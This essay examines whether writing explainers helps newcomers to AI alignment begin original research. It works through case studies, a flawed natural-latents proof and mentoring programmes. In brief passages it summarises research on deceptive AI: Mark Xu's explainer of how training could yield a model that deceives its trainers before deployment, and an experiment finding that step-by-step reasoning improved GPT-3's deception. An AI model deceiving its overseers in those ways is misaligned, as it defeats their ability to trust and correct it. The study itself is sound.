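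This project also began with an assumption in someone else's theorem. As Harwood and colleagues describe it, earlier work had shown that anyone can extract an approximate model of the world from a policy that achieves a wide range of goals. They asked what can still be extracted if the policy is optimal for just one reward function. They also criticised an older theorem for covering only a single time step. That theorem concerns how far a controller can reduce entropy given its information about the environment, and Harwood had written explainers of a result of this kind by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. The paper by Harwood and colleagues ends by listing assumptions to relax next, to allow for policies that randomise or have memory, environments the agent can't fully observe, and agents that fall slightly short of the best performance.

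Harwood's case is the clearest example of an explainer contributing to research. But he also had funding, a mentor who became a co-author, and a question that Wentworth had already written down. Someone on the same fellowship might have proved the same generalisation after reading Wentworth's post, without ever writing an explainer.

### Singular learning theory

Liam Carroll learned to do research before writing the explainers he became known for. His master's thesis at the University of Melbourne was on singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical learning. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Carroll's supervisor, Daniel Murfet, explained the central idea to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. As data arrive, a Bayesian learner balances accuracy against complexity,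 and the theory measures complexity by a learning coefficient, λ. In simple cases, λ is half the number of parameters that a solution has to fix.

To a first approximation, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of *n*L + λ ln *n*, where *n* is the number of examples and L is the average error on each. Suppose one solution pins down eight parameters, so λ = 4, and another pins down ten, so λ = 5, but its average error is 0.01 lower. The learner favours the simpler solution until 0.01*n* exceeds ln *n*, at about 650 examples, and then switches. Researchers call this switch a phase transition. In his October 2021 thesis, Carroll demonstrated phase transitions in small neural networks by varying the distribution they had to learn.

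With a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, Carroll turned his thesis into a series of posts called "Distilling Singular Learning Theory", timed for a June 2023 workshop on singular learning theory and alignment. His *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* also lists a later explainer, written with Edmund Lau, of a 2023 paper on phase transitions. Another grant then paid for independent research. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* page, he co-authored papers during this period on how language models and small regression models develop in stages. He then took a research post at the institute.

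Other people supplied the question behind those papers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked Murfet by email how the theory could contribute to alignment, and Murfet replied that he didn't think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and in mid-2023 he sketched a way of studying how structure forms in a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, several of Murfet's students and others developed this into an agenda called developmental interpretability. Carroll had planned to end his series with a post on alignment, but the agenda got its own post instead.

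Murfet restated one theory in the language of another subject, which exposed a gap in what the field knew. Watanabe's results describe a learner that sees more and more examples, whereas engineers train networks by adjusting them step by step. Murfet told Filan that no rigorous argument connected the two processes, so the researchers had to investigate by experiment. In language models with about three million parameters, they found four or five stages of training, most of them hard to see in the usual plot of error over time.

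Carroll's explainers may well have helped him join this work by making him useful to the group and visible to funders. But they don't show that explaining taught him to do research, because he wrote his thesis first and drew on it for the explainers. The series did directly prompt a question from a reader, who rebuilt the argument for networks whose parameters take only finitely many values, asked in a comment whether singular learning theory added anything to this simpler version, and expanded the comment into a post.

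### A review whose authors moved on

"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques", published in March 2023 by Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, explains and critiques Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised. Lang, Chan and Jenner summarised Wentworth's agenda, related it to earlier work, and gave rigorous statements and proofs for some results that he had only sketched. They then criticised the agenda for its remaining gaps and questioned how much it would help with alignment.

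Some of the main later work by the review's authors was on other subjects, although the review ends by describing gaps that seem an ideal source of research projects. Lang and Jenner, for example, co-wrote a 2024 paper on what goes wrong when people train an AI system by rating behaviour they can only partly observe. Writing the review may have convinced them that the gaps were not worth their time, which would be a useful lesson in choosing problems, but the published record can't confirm this. All three were already researchers, and Jenner had published his own research agenda on abstraction a month before the review appeared, so his interest in open questions about the subject can't have come from publishing the review.

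### Mark Xu's two kinds of writing

Mark Xu was Wentworth's example of a distiller who intended to do research later. In 2020 Xu published *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, which explains an argument by Evan Hubinger and others that training may produce AI systems that behave well only until people deploy them. Xu wrote that very little of the content was original and that his contributions were fleshing out the arguments and constructing examples. In one example, a made-up model with four numerical properties becomes able to deceive its trainers at step 125, long before it acquires the right goal. Xu also gave reasons the argument might fail. One is that a model that cares only about its current round of training gains nothing from deception, and he called this a promising research direction.

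Xu's list of forum posts shows that he was distilling other people's work and writing original research during the same period. In spring and summer 2021 he published digests of other people's papers and a guide to a theorem about logical uncertainty, along with original posts on agents, deception and forecasting. That December, Christiano's Alignment Research Center released the report he co-wrote on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Four months later, Wentworth presented him as a future researcher.

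Xu's 2022 essay on theoretical research drew mostly on long conversations with Christiano, so it is also a distillation. Xu describes a loop in which the researcher decides what should happen in realistic cases, works out what that implies for very simple ones, proposes a general method, and then looks for cases where it fails. In one of his simple cases, an AI system should report whether a diamond is still in a vault. Two cameras film the vault, and each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. If a single hack always affects both cameras, "the diamond is there" and "someone has hacked the cameras" play the same logical role, and no method could tell them apart. Simplifying the problem until it became impossible led Xu to ask what real situations contain that the example leaves out.

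Xu would start to worry after about three days on any one of these steps, and expected concrete progress within days or weeks. Feedback can come that quickly because the loop starts from a task that someone has already chosen. The loop trains people to form and refute conjectures, but it is doubtful that it would help them find the task, and one commenter thought it might even get in the way. The commenter pointed out that Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* without a precise goal, and later went more than a year without obvious progress between noticing artificial selection and seeing how selection could happen in nature. Xu had presented the method as one way to do one kind of research.

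It is hard to say what the distillations contributed. Xu did both kinds of work from early on, alongside experienced researchers who had problems to share. Someone with that ability and those contacts might have joined Christiano's centre without writing any explainers.

### The explainers that led nowhere

People know about Harwood, Carroll and Xu because they went on to do research, and we rarely hear about writers who explained a few theorems and then took jobs elsewhere. *Our Writings*, a list of posts from the group around Harwood's fellowship, includes at least six that explain existing theorems, papers or concepts and only one, Harwood's, that opens by announcing a new proof. These counts are a crude guide to how often explanations lead to research, since a post can contribute something new without a proof, and some of the writers may have published results elsewhere.

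Training programmes are in a better position to find out, because they know who applied and whom they turned away, but so far they have not published the comparison. An audit of 17 programmes, excerpted alongside *AI safety for dummies like me* on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that none had used a matched control group, assigned people at random or followed up with rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had just asked the participants. A programme with two dozen newcomers could randomly assign half of them to write an explainer while the others spent the same weeks reading and discussing the same papers. Researchers could then judge the questions each newcomer proposed without knowing which group the newcomer was in.

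## What followed when two researchers worked through a published proof?

In autumn 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who wrote the good regulator explainer, began studying a new proof by John Wentworth and David Lorell. They wanted practice with proofs of this kind and hoped to improve one of its numerical bounds, but they ended up showing that the proof was wrong. Both pairs wrote publicly about what they did at each stage, so readers can tell how much careful reading, testing, and other people each contributed to that result.

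### What is a natural latent?

The proof belongs to Wentworth's work on whether very different minds arrive at the same concepts. Two people can predict the same events equally well while thinking in different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one person can be sure that their concept translates into the other's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

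One of their examples is the temperature shared by two separate chunks of gas. Anyone who measures the molecules in either chunk can work out the temperature. Someone who already knows it learns nothing more about one chunk by studying the other.

Call the two observations X and Y and the latent Λ. The conditional mutual information I(X;Λ|Y) is the amount, in bits, that X adds about Λ for someone who already knows Y. Λ is a natural latent, to within an error ε, if it meets three conditions:

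- I(X;Λ|Y) ≤ ε, so X adds almost nothing about Λ for someone who knows Y.
- I(Y;Λ|X) ≤ ε, so Y adds almost nothing about Λ for someone who knows X.
- I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, so Λ accounts for almost everything that X and Y have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions on Λ and a single observation "redundancy" and the condition on X and Y "mediation". *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates their main theorem in this language.

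A latent can meet all three conditions and still contain information unrelated to X and Y. Suppose X and Y both record the same coin toss, and Λ consists of that toss plus the toss of another coin that nobody recorded. All three errors are zero, but someone who sees X is still missing one bit of Λ. A *deterministic* natural latent rules this out by replacing the redundancy conditions with H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε, where H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X. In this example, removing the unrecorded toss from Λ satisfies the new conditions. Wentworth and Lorell call the looser version "stochastic" because it allows Λ to include randomness of its own.

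The stricter version guarantees translation. Suppose Alice's concept Λ is a deterministic natural latent, and Bob's concept M accounts for what X and Y have in common. For someone who knows M, the remaining uncertainty about Λ consists of the part X would resolve and the part it wouldn't, so H(Λ|M) ≤ I(Λ;X|M) + H(Λ|X). Since Y almost determines Λ, X can reveal little about Λ beyond what it reveals about Y, so I(Λ;X|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(Λ|Y). Bob's concept therefore almost determines Alice's if I(X;Y|M), H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are all small. The converse also holds. Bob could use X or Y itself as his concept, so translation is guaranteed for every concept Bob might use only if Alice's concept can be computed from either observation alone.

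Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted a way to convert them into deterministic ones. They conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, then a deterministic one exists with error at most a modest multiple of ε. The conversion is easy when the errors are exactly zero, because the irrelevant parts of the stochastic latent can be discarded.

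Small errors make the problem hard, as one participant found by working through an example with 32 coins. The coins are labelled from 00000 to 11111, and their chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times to get X, then another 200 times to get Y. The full label accounts for everything X and Y share, but 200 tosses aren't enough to determine its last digits. The participant suggested keeping only the first digit, which is easy to infer from either set of tosses. Wentworth pointed out that this breaks the mediation condition, since two coins with the same first digit can still behave very differently. Any proof has to show that some compromise between mediation and ease of inference always works.

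In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. On 22 August they announced their success in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) and closed the bounty. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

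### The step that failed

The August proof begins by replacing the latent, Λ, with a substitute, Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given Y. The substitute depends on X only through Y, so one redundancy error becomes exactly zero. The rest of the proof relies on that zero to merge values of the latent until a deterministic latent is left. This is useful only if the replacement doesn't make the other errors much worse. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) was supposed to show that if both redundancy errors start at ε or less, neither exceeds 9ε afterward.

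Their errors are KL divergences. The KL divergence from P to Q, ΣP ln(P/Q), is the expected extra log loss from predicting with the probabilities Q when the true ones are P. It is hard to work with because it doesn't behave like a distance, so the researchers looked for a case where it nearly does.

They first showed that any example can be scaled down. If the latent is hidden most of the time and revealed only with a small probability *z*, every error shrinks by the factor *z*, so a ratio that holds for all tiny errors must hold for large ones too. For tiny errors, they then replaced the KL divergence with a second-order approximation, 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice a squared straight-line distance. Finally, they covered the distance they needed to bound in three steps, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The total distance is therefore at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε. They remarked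 that using two steps would reduce the nine to four, the sort of improvement Gillen and Harwood hoped to make.

The approximation is accurate only when Q/P is close to 1. Scaling down shrinks P and Q together, so their difference vanishes but their ratio stays the same. Gillen and Harwood illustrated this with a variable that equals 0 with probability P(0) = *zp* under one distribution and Q(0) = *zq* under the other. When *z* is small, the true divergence is about *zp*(ln(*p*/*q*) − 1 + *q*/*p*), and the approximation gives about 2*zp*(1 − √(*q*/*p*))².

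If *q*/*p* is 0.81, the true divergence is 1.04 times the estimate. If *q*/*p* is 1/10,000, the true divergence is about 8.21*zp* and the estimate is about 1.96*zp*, so the true value is 4.2 times as large. Making *z* smaller doesn't reduce this ratio, because *z* cancels out.

One of the proof's authors initially thought the problem might not be fatal, since the neglected terms shrink to zero as *z* falls. But the divergence shrinks at the same rate, so the estimate remains wrong by the same factor. After looking at the code and the mathematics, the authors agreed that scaling down doesn't provide the closeness the approximation requires.

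The proof is faulty, and a small example shows that the theorem is also false. Let X be a fair coin toss. If X is heads, Y is heads. If X is tails, Y is tails, except for a one-in-a-million chance of heads. The latent Λ is always "no" when X is tails, and is "yes" or "no" with equal probability when X is heads.

Here X contains everything Y could reveal about Λ, so one redundancy error is zero. The other, I(X;Λ|Y), is about 0.5 millionths of a bit. When Λ′ is drawn from Y, the rare mistaken case has X tails and Y heads, so Λ′ has an even chance of being "yes". That outcome is almost impossible given X alone, so it carries a large penalty in the KL divergence when it happens. The new error, I(Y;Λ′|X), is about 5.1 millionths of a bit, roughly ten times the larger of the original errors.

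Each further thousandfold reduction in the mistake rate adds about 5 to that ratio, so replacing nine with a bigger number wouldn't make the theorem true. (The theorem assumed that no combination of values has probability zero, but replacing the zeros with tiny positive probabilities barely changes the figures.) With a mistake rate of one in a hundred, however, the ratio is only 3.5, so anyone who checked the theorem on an ordinary-looking example would have found nothing wrong.

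### Reading the proof did not reveal the mistake

Gillen and Harwood report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found the flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. They did not notice it while reading. One of them told Wentworth and Lorell that they had gone through the proof carefully and "felt confident of every step".

Gillen and Harwood discovered the problem through a numerical search. They wanted evidence that a tighter bound was possible before trying to prove one, so they had a computer look for the worst case. It found a ratio that contradicted the theorem. One of them was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for it in the code.

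That was a sensible first guess, because the troublesome distributions put nearly all their probability on one outcome. A version that Wentworth and Lorell tested later included a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1, which can lead to wrong results. Gillen and Harwood recalculated with SymPy, a program that can work to as many digits as the user wants, and the ratio was still above 10. They now knew that some step in the proof had to be false, and they went back to find it. Understanding and verifying the flaw took several more days, partly because a bug in SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexamples until the ratio had no upper limit.

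Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar counterexamples in their own searches but dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood persisted until they had ruled out numerical error. Expertise in the theory can't explain the difference, because Wentworth and Lorell knew it better than anyone.

Another reader had come close to the weak point without any computation. While everyone still believed the proof, this commenter wrote that everything made sense except the scaling step, which felt like magic and made them suspicious, and asked how the authors had thought of it. The author who replied had tried many angles on the problem, including looking for ways to transform a latent, and scaling down the errors was more or less the first transformation the author tried. The pair had already worked out the approximation by then, so they only had to connect the two. The mistake was in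 that connection. Scaling shrinks the errors, and the approximation holds for distributions that are close in ratio, but scaling doesn't make distributions close in ratio. The commenter's suspicion was a good start on a research question, but apparently nobody pursued it.

If Gillen and Harwood had written an explainer when they felt sure of every step, it would probably have repeated the error, perhaps more persuasively than the original. They still needed to study the proof to know what to compute and which result should have been impossible, and to find the false step once they knew there was one. But they combined close study with an independent test, and neither of them was rewriting the proof for other readers, so the case is only indirect evidence about distillation.

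### Repairing the result took ten months

Wentworth and Lorell soon put the probability at over 80% that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The conversion was again unproved, but the translation guarantee still held because it starts from the deterministic conditions and doesn't need the conversion.

They posted each attempted repair as they made it. Lorell refuted one general conjecture numerically. With some help from a language model, the two then proved a narrower claim, in which the error after resampling is measured under the original distribution. This avoids the large penalty in the coin example, because the original latent is never "yes" when X is tails.

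At the end of October, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) proved a version of the failed theorem by measuring errors differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. No probability can be more than twice the average, so a very unequal pair can add only a limited amount to the divergence. In the example with *zp* and *zq*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence levels off at about 0.35*zp* as *q* shrinks, while the KL divergence keeps growing. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so an argument by hops works without approximation. Lorell showed that, after resampling, no error exceeds five times the sum of the original three.

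Lorell was unsure whether the field should adopt Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it looked somewhat ad hoc beside KL divergence, which has a well-understood meaning. One commenter argued that KL suits the subject because minds should prefer models that compress and predict well. Another guessed that the KL version had failed because its assumptions limit errors on outcomes that were originally likely, but resampling can make other outcomes more likely. The coin example fails for that reason. Lorell's theorem was an advance, but it didn't settle the conjecture for KL divergence.

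Gillen and Harwood kept working on that conjecture part-time and reported on it in January 2026. They noted that three simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent, which doesn't depend on the observations X and Y, has a total error of I(X;Y). A latent that copies X has an error of H(X|Y), and one that copies Y has an error of H(Y|X).

Suppose X and Y are fair coin tosses that agree 89% of the time. All three simple latents then have a total error of about 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent does better by reporting the shared value with 95% probability when X and Y agree, and tossing its own fair coin when they disagree. Its total error is about 0.275 bits, so the deterministic latents' error is about 1.82 times as large. That was the largest reliable ratio Gillen and Harwood found, despite tens of hours of automated searching that also covered variables with three values.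 For pairs of fair coins, they nearly proved that no latent beats theirs. They showed that small changes to it always make it worse, but hadn't ruled out that a very different latent could do better.

They also hoped to prove the general case by showing that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of the three simple ones. They couldn't prove this, and a commenter gave a counterexample. Let X and Y each be a string of 2*k* random bits, with the first *k* bits the same in both and the rest independent. The shared bits form a perfect natural latent with no error, yet each of the simple latents has an error of *k* bits. Harwood and Gillen's idea was an original conjecture, specific enough for somebody to refute in a few lines. They had tested it on small cases, where it looks plausible because the variables are too small to have both a shared part and a private part.

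In January they had speculated that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof after about a month of experimenting with AI models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it shows that the sum of the deterministic errors need never exceed 1771 times the sum of the stochastic ones. A contributor using Anthropic's Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698, and later work brought it down to 96. Another contributor found that the constant can't be lower than about 1.948, so Gillen and Harwood's searches had missed the worst case.

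Computer checking guarantees that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that it proves the statement they meant. Someone else had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and with a short addition, Lorell's proof covered that version too.

Lorell didn't publish a prose explanation, joking that the proof was unfit for human company. Lorell also admitted to not having gone over its internals carefully. One contributor thought a proof with a nearly optimal constant would reveal far more about why the result holds than a looser one does. The theorem is now certain, but why it holds is still unclear. Explaining this proof would be unusually close to research, because there may be no author who already understands it and can answer questions.

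### Could newcomers have done the same?

Neither Gillen nor Harwood was a beginner. The *Contributors* page of Harwood's research group lists his physics doctorate from University College London, on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, and a place at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. By autumn 2025 he had extended the good regulator theorem and was helping to run the Dovetail fellowship, which hosted the project. He already knew the bounty problem because Wentworth had been tagging him in updates on it.

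Gillen had been posting alignment research since 2022. Early posts included "Explaining inner alignment to myself" and a co-written distillation of a theory of very wide neural networks. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* mentions completing the second round of MATS. According to Gillen's profile, Gillen later worked on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then did independent research on ontology identification, the study of how to find human concepts inside an AI system's model of the world. This is close to the problem natural latents are meant to solve.

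Both men had therefore written explainers years or months before this project, and Harwood still writes them. In *Condensation*, Harwood (2026) works closely through another researcher's theory of concepts and says that this kind of reading helps with understanding new ideas. Their histories fit the view that explaining and original research support each other, but fit equally well with the view that people good at one are usually good at the other.

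A newcomer could do some of what the researchers did. Searching for a distribution that violates a published inequality takes some programming and a first course in information theory, and a newcomer could learn to repeat a suspicious calculation at higher precision. Finding the false step afterwards took more mathematical skill, though by then the researchers knew it existed. They found the flaw within weeks, but neither they nor the original authors could prove the conjecture unaided in the months that followed. The episode counts against Yudkowsky's claim that noticing flaws takes the same ability as producing the work.

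This case doesn't show how often such study leads to new research. Many people read the August proof, and most of the comments congratulated its authors. Someone used an AI model to search for counterexamples to Lorell's Jensen–Shannon theorem and found none, as expected for a true theorem. A newcomer who spends 20 hours on a correct proof will learn the techniques but won't find a research problem.

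Gillen and Harwood didn't have to choose a problem either. Wentworth and Lorell had defined natural latents, stated the conjecture, argued that it mattered and offered a bounty on it. They had also pointed out where the bound could be improved. When the proof failed, Gillen and Harwood returned to the bounty question, which they had originally intended to work on. It is debatable whether the question deserved so much effort. One contributor, who extended the 2026 proof to any number of observations, called it a fun challenge but didn't think it especially important to the wider work on natural abstractions.

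## Why do some newcomers stall once they know the existing ideas?

Gillen and Harwood already had a question to work on when the proof failed. Many newcomers finish months of reading without one. Some of them can explain the main arguments, and experienced researchers agree that they understand the problem, but they don't go on to start a research direction.

Two programmes in conceptual research have published frank accounts of what their participants produced. The Dovetail fellowship, which Harwood attended and later helped to run, encouraged people to write explainers. The earlier programme, Refine, didn't, so its results are about learning the field's ideas in general, not distillation.

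### Refine

Refine ran from August to October 2022 at the alignment company Conjecture. Adam Shimi, who led it, wanted more researchers like Wentworth and Christiano, each with an agenda radically different from the existing ones. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that the usual training works against this, because newcomers who learn from established researchers also absorb their basic assumptions about what the problem is. People who start alone avoid those assumptions but get almost no feedback. Shimi therefore offered himself as a generalist mentor who could see merits and faults in almost any approach without steering people towards his own topic.

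Shimi chose five participants, looking first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, then for an understanding of alignment. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot independently, and one was fairly new to it. They spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how researchers come to know things about alignment. Over the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, useful parts and failings with Shimi. They then either followed up the questions this raised or wrote up the idea and started on another.

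A few weeks after the Refine programme ended, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 on its original target. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, two participants were pursuing their own research bets that were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a research bet, another had found a neglected way to help build the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Yet all five had learned what Shimi called a deep model of the problem, and several alignment researchers had told him so, though some were less complimentary. Some participants had also worked in alignment beforehand. The group had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

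Refine's cohort of five was too small to establish much about its success rate. If each graduate had a one-in-five chance of eventually meeting the target, a cohort this size would still have no successes about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The verdict also came early. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, helped start developmental interpretability the following year, so a later count might have been more favorable.

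Shimi blamed three parts of the programme. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he drew similar people and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist, for example. He should also have selected only people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with working independently, generated their own ideas, and learned from their mistakes. Most participants scored well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve. Finally, the programme spent its early weeks mostly on his own ideas about method and on feedback. He now thought people should begin by finding as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, while also surveying current research and doing exercises such as explaining how a piece of work would lead to a solution. If participants had started with a good model of the problem, they would have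 needed less help making their ideas relevant to it.

Shimi later doubted that training people to find new directions was the right goal, because it leaves the hardest question, what concretely has to happen for alignment to succeed, to the next generation. He thought this might be reasonable if advanced AI were a long way off, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he had a plan for tackling that question and preferred to spend his time on it, so Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Even if he was right to doubt the goal, Refine's participants had gained the understanding they needed without developing the new agendas he expected to follow.

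### The Dovetail fellowship

Alex Altair had the more modest aim of finding people to help with an agenda Altair already had in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. In 2025 Dovetail reported on a fellowship that had begun in autumn 2024. Fourteen people applied and Altair accepted three, who joined someone from an earlier project. The four fellows were paid $25 an hour, and by mid-February they had received a total of about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work.

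They had published four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts, but no papers. Altair attributed the lack of papers to a lack of results, apparently not counting the small ones.

Altair gave several reasons for encouraging people to write explainers. Most research is badly explained, partly because academic incentives reward papers that are hard to read. People starting a project are already struggling with unfamiliar papers, so they may as well do it in writing, where they can see exactly what they don't understand and decide whether to pursue it. They also get practice for explaining their own results later. Altair thought the explainers had been worth the time so far, but admitted that a good one takes a long time to write, arguably at the expense of new results.

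Writing an explainer could take a large share of a fellow's time. A thousand hours split among four people is 250 hours each, or about six weeks of full-time work spread over three months. A fellow who spent 80 hours on an explainer (an invented figure, since Altair didn't publish a breakdown) would have used about a third of their time.

Altair also concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed. In an earlier project Altair led at AI Safety Camp, most of the three months had likewise gone on learning the basics. Experimental projects often produce papers in that time because researchers can train a small model, run a test and report whatever they find. Altair accepted some of the blame, saying that others had achieved similar theoretical results in three months and that four separate projects had been too many for one mentor to follow.

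After both projects, Altair was struck by how independent writing skill is from research skill, which seems to count against the argument that good distillers and good researchers have very similar skills. This is one mentor's impression of a handful of people, but Altair had watched the same people attempt both writing and research.

Altair extended the fellowship by another four months. For the next round, Dovetail (2025) advertised ten weeks, with a full year for some fellows, and warned applicants that results in this field usually take longer than ten weeks. It estimated that people need about six weeks to get up to speed, down from three months. The two estimates may describe the same number of hours, because the first cohort's three months contained only about six weeks of full-time work.

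The 2025 call also listed problems that fellows could take on. These included writing an explainer of a theorem about dynamical systems, working on the natural latents problem, and adapting the theorem about extracting a world model from an agent that achieves a wide range of goals. The adaptation would involve finding a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result.

Less than five months after applications closed, one of the fellows had a paper extending this theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). An agent's choices can reveal its environment. For example, suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3, and the agent has to push it 100 times. Before starting, the agent must bet on whether the door will open more than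 *k* times or at most *k* times. An agent that always makes the better bet will choose "more" for every *k* up to 29 and "at most" from 30 upwards, so someone who sees only the bets can infer that the probability is about 0.3.

Cifuentes showed that this also applies to an agent that sometimes bets at random, provided it succeeds often enough, even though a single bet by such an agent proves nothing. If its chance of success is never more than 10% below the best possible, it has to favour the likelier outcome whenever that outcome's probability is above about 56%. In the door example, this still locates the switch to within a step or two. Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough, which is close to what the call had asked for. The paper is good evidence that a fellow can form and prove new claims within a few months, but it doesn't show whether the same person could have found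 the topic without help.

Other fellows from that round also produced original work. Cross wrote a post called "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured" and gave a talk with the same title in Dovetail's closing series. The series also included an introduction to computational mechanics, so explaining existing work was still part of the programme. For the following round, Dovetail (2026) offered ten weeks at £30 an hour. It gave applicants one-page descriptions of several problems and invited them to propose others. The later rounds therefore did better at producing results, but many of the questions still came from the mentors.

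### People who got stuck

Few people write about giving up on research, and the available accounts are about study and research in general rather than distillation specifically. They give conflicting explanations of what went wrong.

Jay Bailey was a software engineer who received a five-month grant to study alignment, and wrote about it in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. The grant led to a place at MATS, but by Bailey's own account in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey had no goal beyond getting in. Bailey studied mathematics there, hoping to help solve the whole alignment problem, and got little done while waiting for a project.

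In the one exception, Bailey and another participant wondered whether getting GPT-3 to reason step by step would make it better at deception. They tested the idea, found that it did, and wrote it up within a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish, for fear of helping people build more capable systems, and Bailey took less initiative after that.

Bailey then switched to studying the inner workings of AI models and applied to the fellowship again. The application included two weeks of research with a partner, who already had an idea and did most of the work. When they separated after a week, Bailey "had no clue what I was doing" and gave up a few days later. Bailey eventually found a useful role doing engineering for another researcher, and then a job with the British government's AI task force.

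Another software developer, who writes as rmoehn, left the field after four years. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), rmoehn blames this on a strategic mistake, which was trying to produce results and get hired from the start instead of learning machine learning first. rmoehn revised this in a note nine months later, suggesting that the projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area. rmoehn doesn't seem to have lacked ideas, having written 23 definitions of possible alignment projects before choosing one. It was harder to judge whether the work was any good, because software either works or doesn't, while research always left rmoehn doubting whether it was useful.

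Bailey and rmoehn drew opposite lessons about study. Bailey regretted spending so much time on mathematics, while rmoehn regretted not learning the basics earlier. Either could be right about their own case, but both were explaining their difficulties in hindsight, and neither could test the alternative.

Some people don't notice that choosing a question is a separate task from learning the existing ideas. *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research* reflects on a six-month grant for mastering the background to the subject, and its advice is almost entirely about what to read. That was reasonable given the grant's purpose, but someone who followed this advice for six months would get little practice in deciding what to work on.

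At least four explanations fit some of these cases. Newcomers may never have practised choosing questions, or they may have adopted the assumptions of the people they studied. Their programmes may have ended too soon, or they may have been unsuited to this kind of research.

### Did they lack practice?

Newcomers can write an explainer or solve a problem from a mentor's list without deciding which question deserves months of work, so they may well be bad at making that decision. This fits well with Dovetail producing work on supplied problems while new agendas remain rare. It also fits with Bailey losing direction as soon as the partner who had brought the idea was gone.

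Refine doesn't fit this explanation well, because its participants spent ten weeks proposing ideas and discussing their faults, and none produced a radically new agenda. The 23 project definitions don't fit it well either. But proposing a question is easier than judging whether it is a good one. Refine's participants heard one mentor's opinion quickly, and had no time to find out whether a question was worth months of work. They practised forming ideas much more than selecting problems, so lack of practice could still explain why their ideas didn't lead further.

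A programme could test this by giving two randomly chosen groups the same papers and the same number of hours. One group would write explainers. The other would rank open questions from the papers and compare their rankings with those of experts. Both groups would then propose questions in a subject new to all of them. If the ranking group proposed better questions, neither extra time nor knowing less about the subject's leading authors could explain it, and random assignment would make a difference in talent unlikely.

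### Did they adopt someone else's assumptions?

Suppose a newcomer learns about alignment by explaining the argument that an unsure AI system should ask before acting. They will probably think of questions about the user, such as how often the user makes mistakes or what happens when two users disagree. They may never ask whether training would produce a system that is unsure in the right way, because the argument starts with a system that already is. That starting point will seem more natural as they get to know the argument better.

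This was Shimi's main worry before Refine, and at least one other mentor shares it. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt advises newcomers to assume that they already defer to other people on many important questions without having decided to. tsvibt spent about a decade on the problem and mentored several people, by their own account with unknown success. Distillers may be especially prone to deferring because they have to represent an author's view faithfully. Psychologists have found that knowledge can hold experts back in a similar way.

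Refine didn't turn out to be a clean test of whether mentors' assumptions hold newcomers back. Shimi tried to keep his own assumptions out of the mentoring, but the participants' bets still resembled established approaches. That might mean that mentors' assumptions were never the obstacle. But the participants had plenty of opportunity to pick up the field's assumptions elsewhere, because two of them already knew the field well and the reading group covered posts by Christiano, Wentworth, Hubinger and two other established researchers before the programme began. Even so, Shimi wanted future participants to see more of the existing research at the start, provided they also attacked it.

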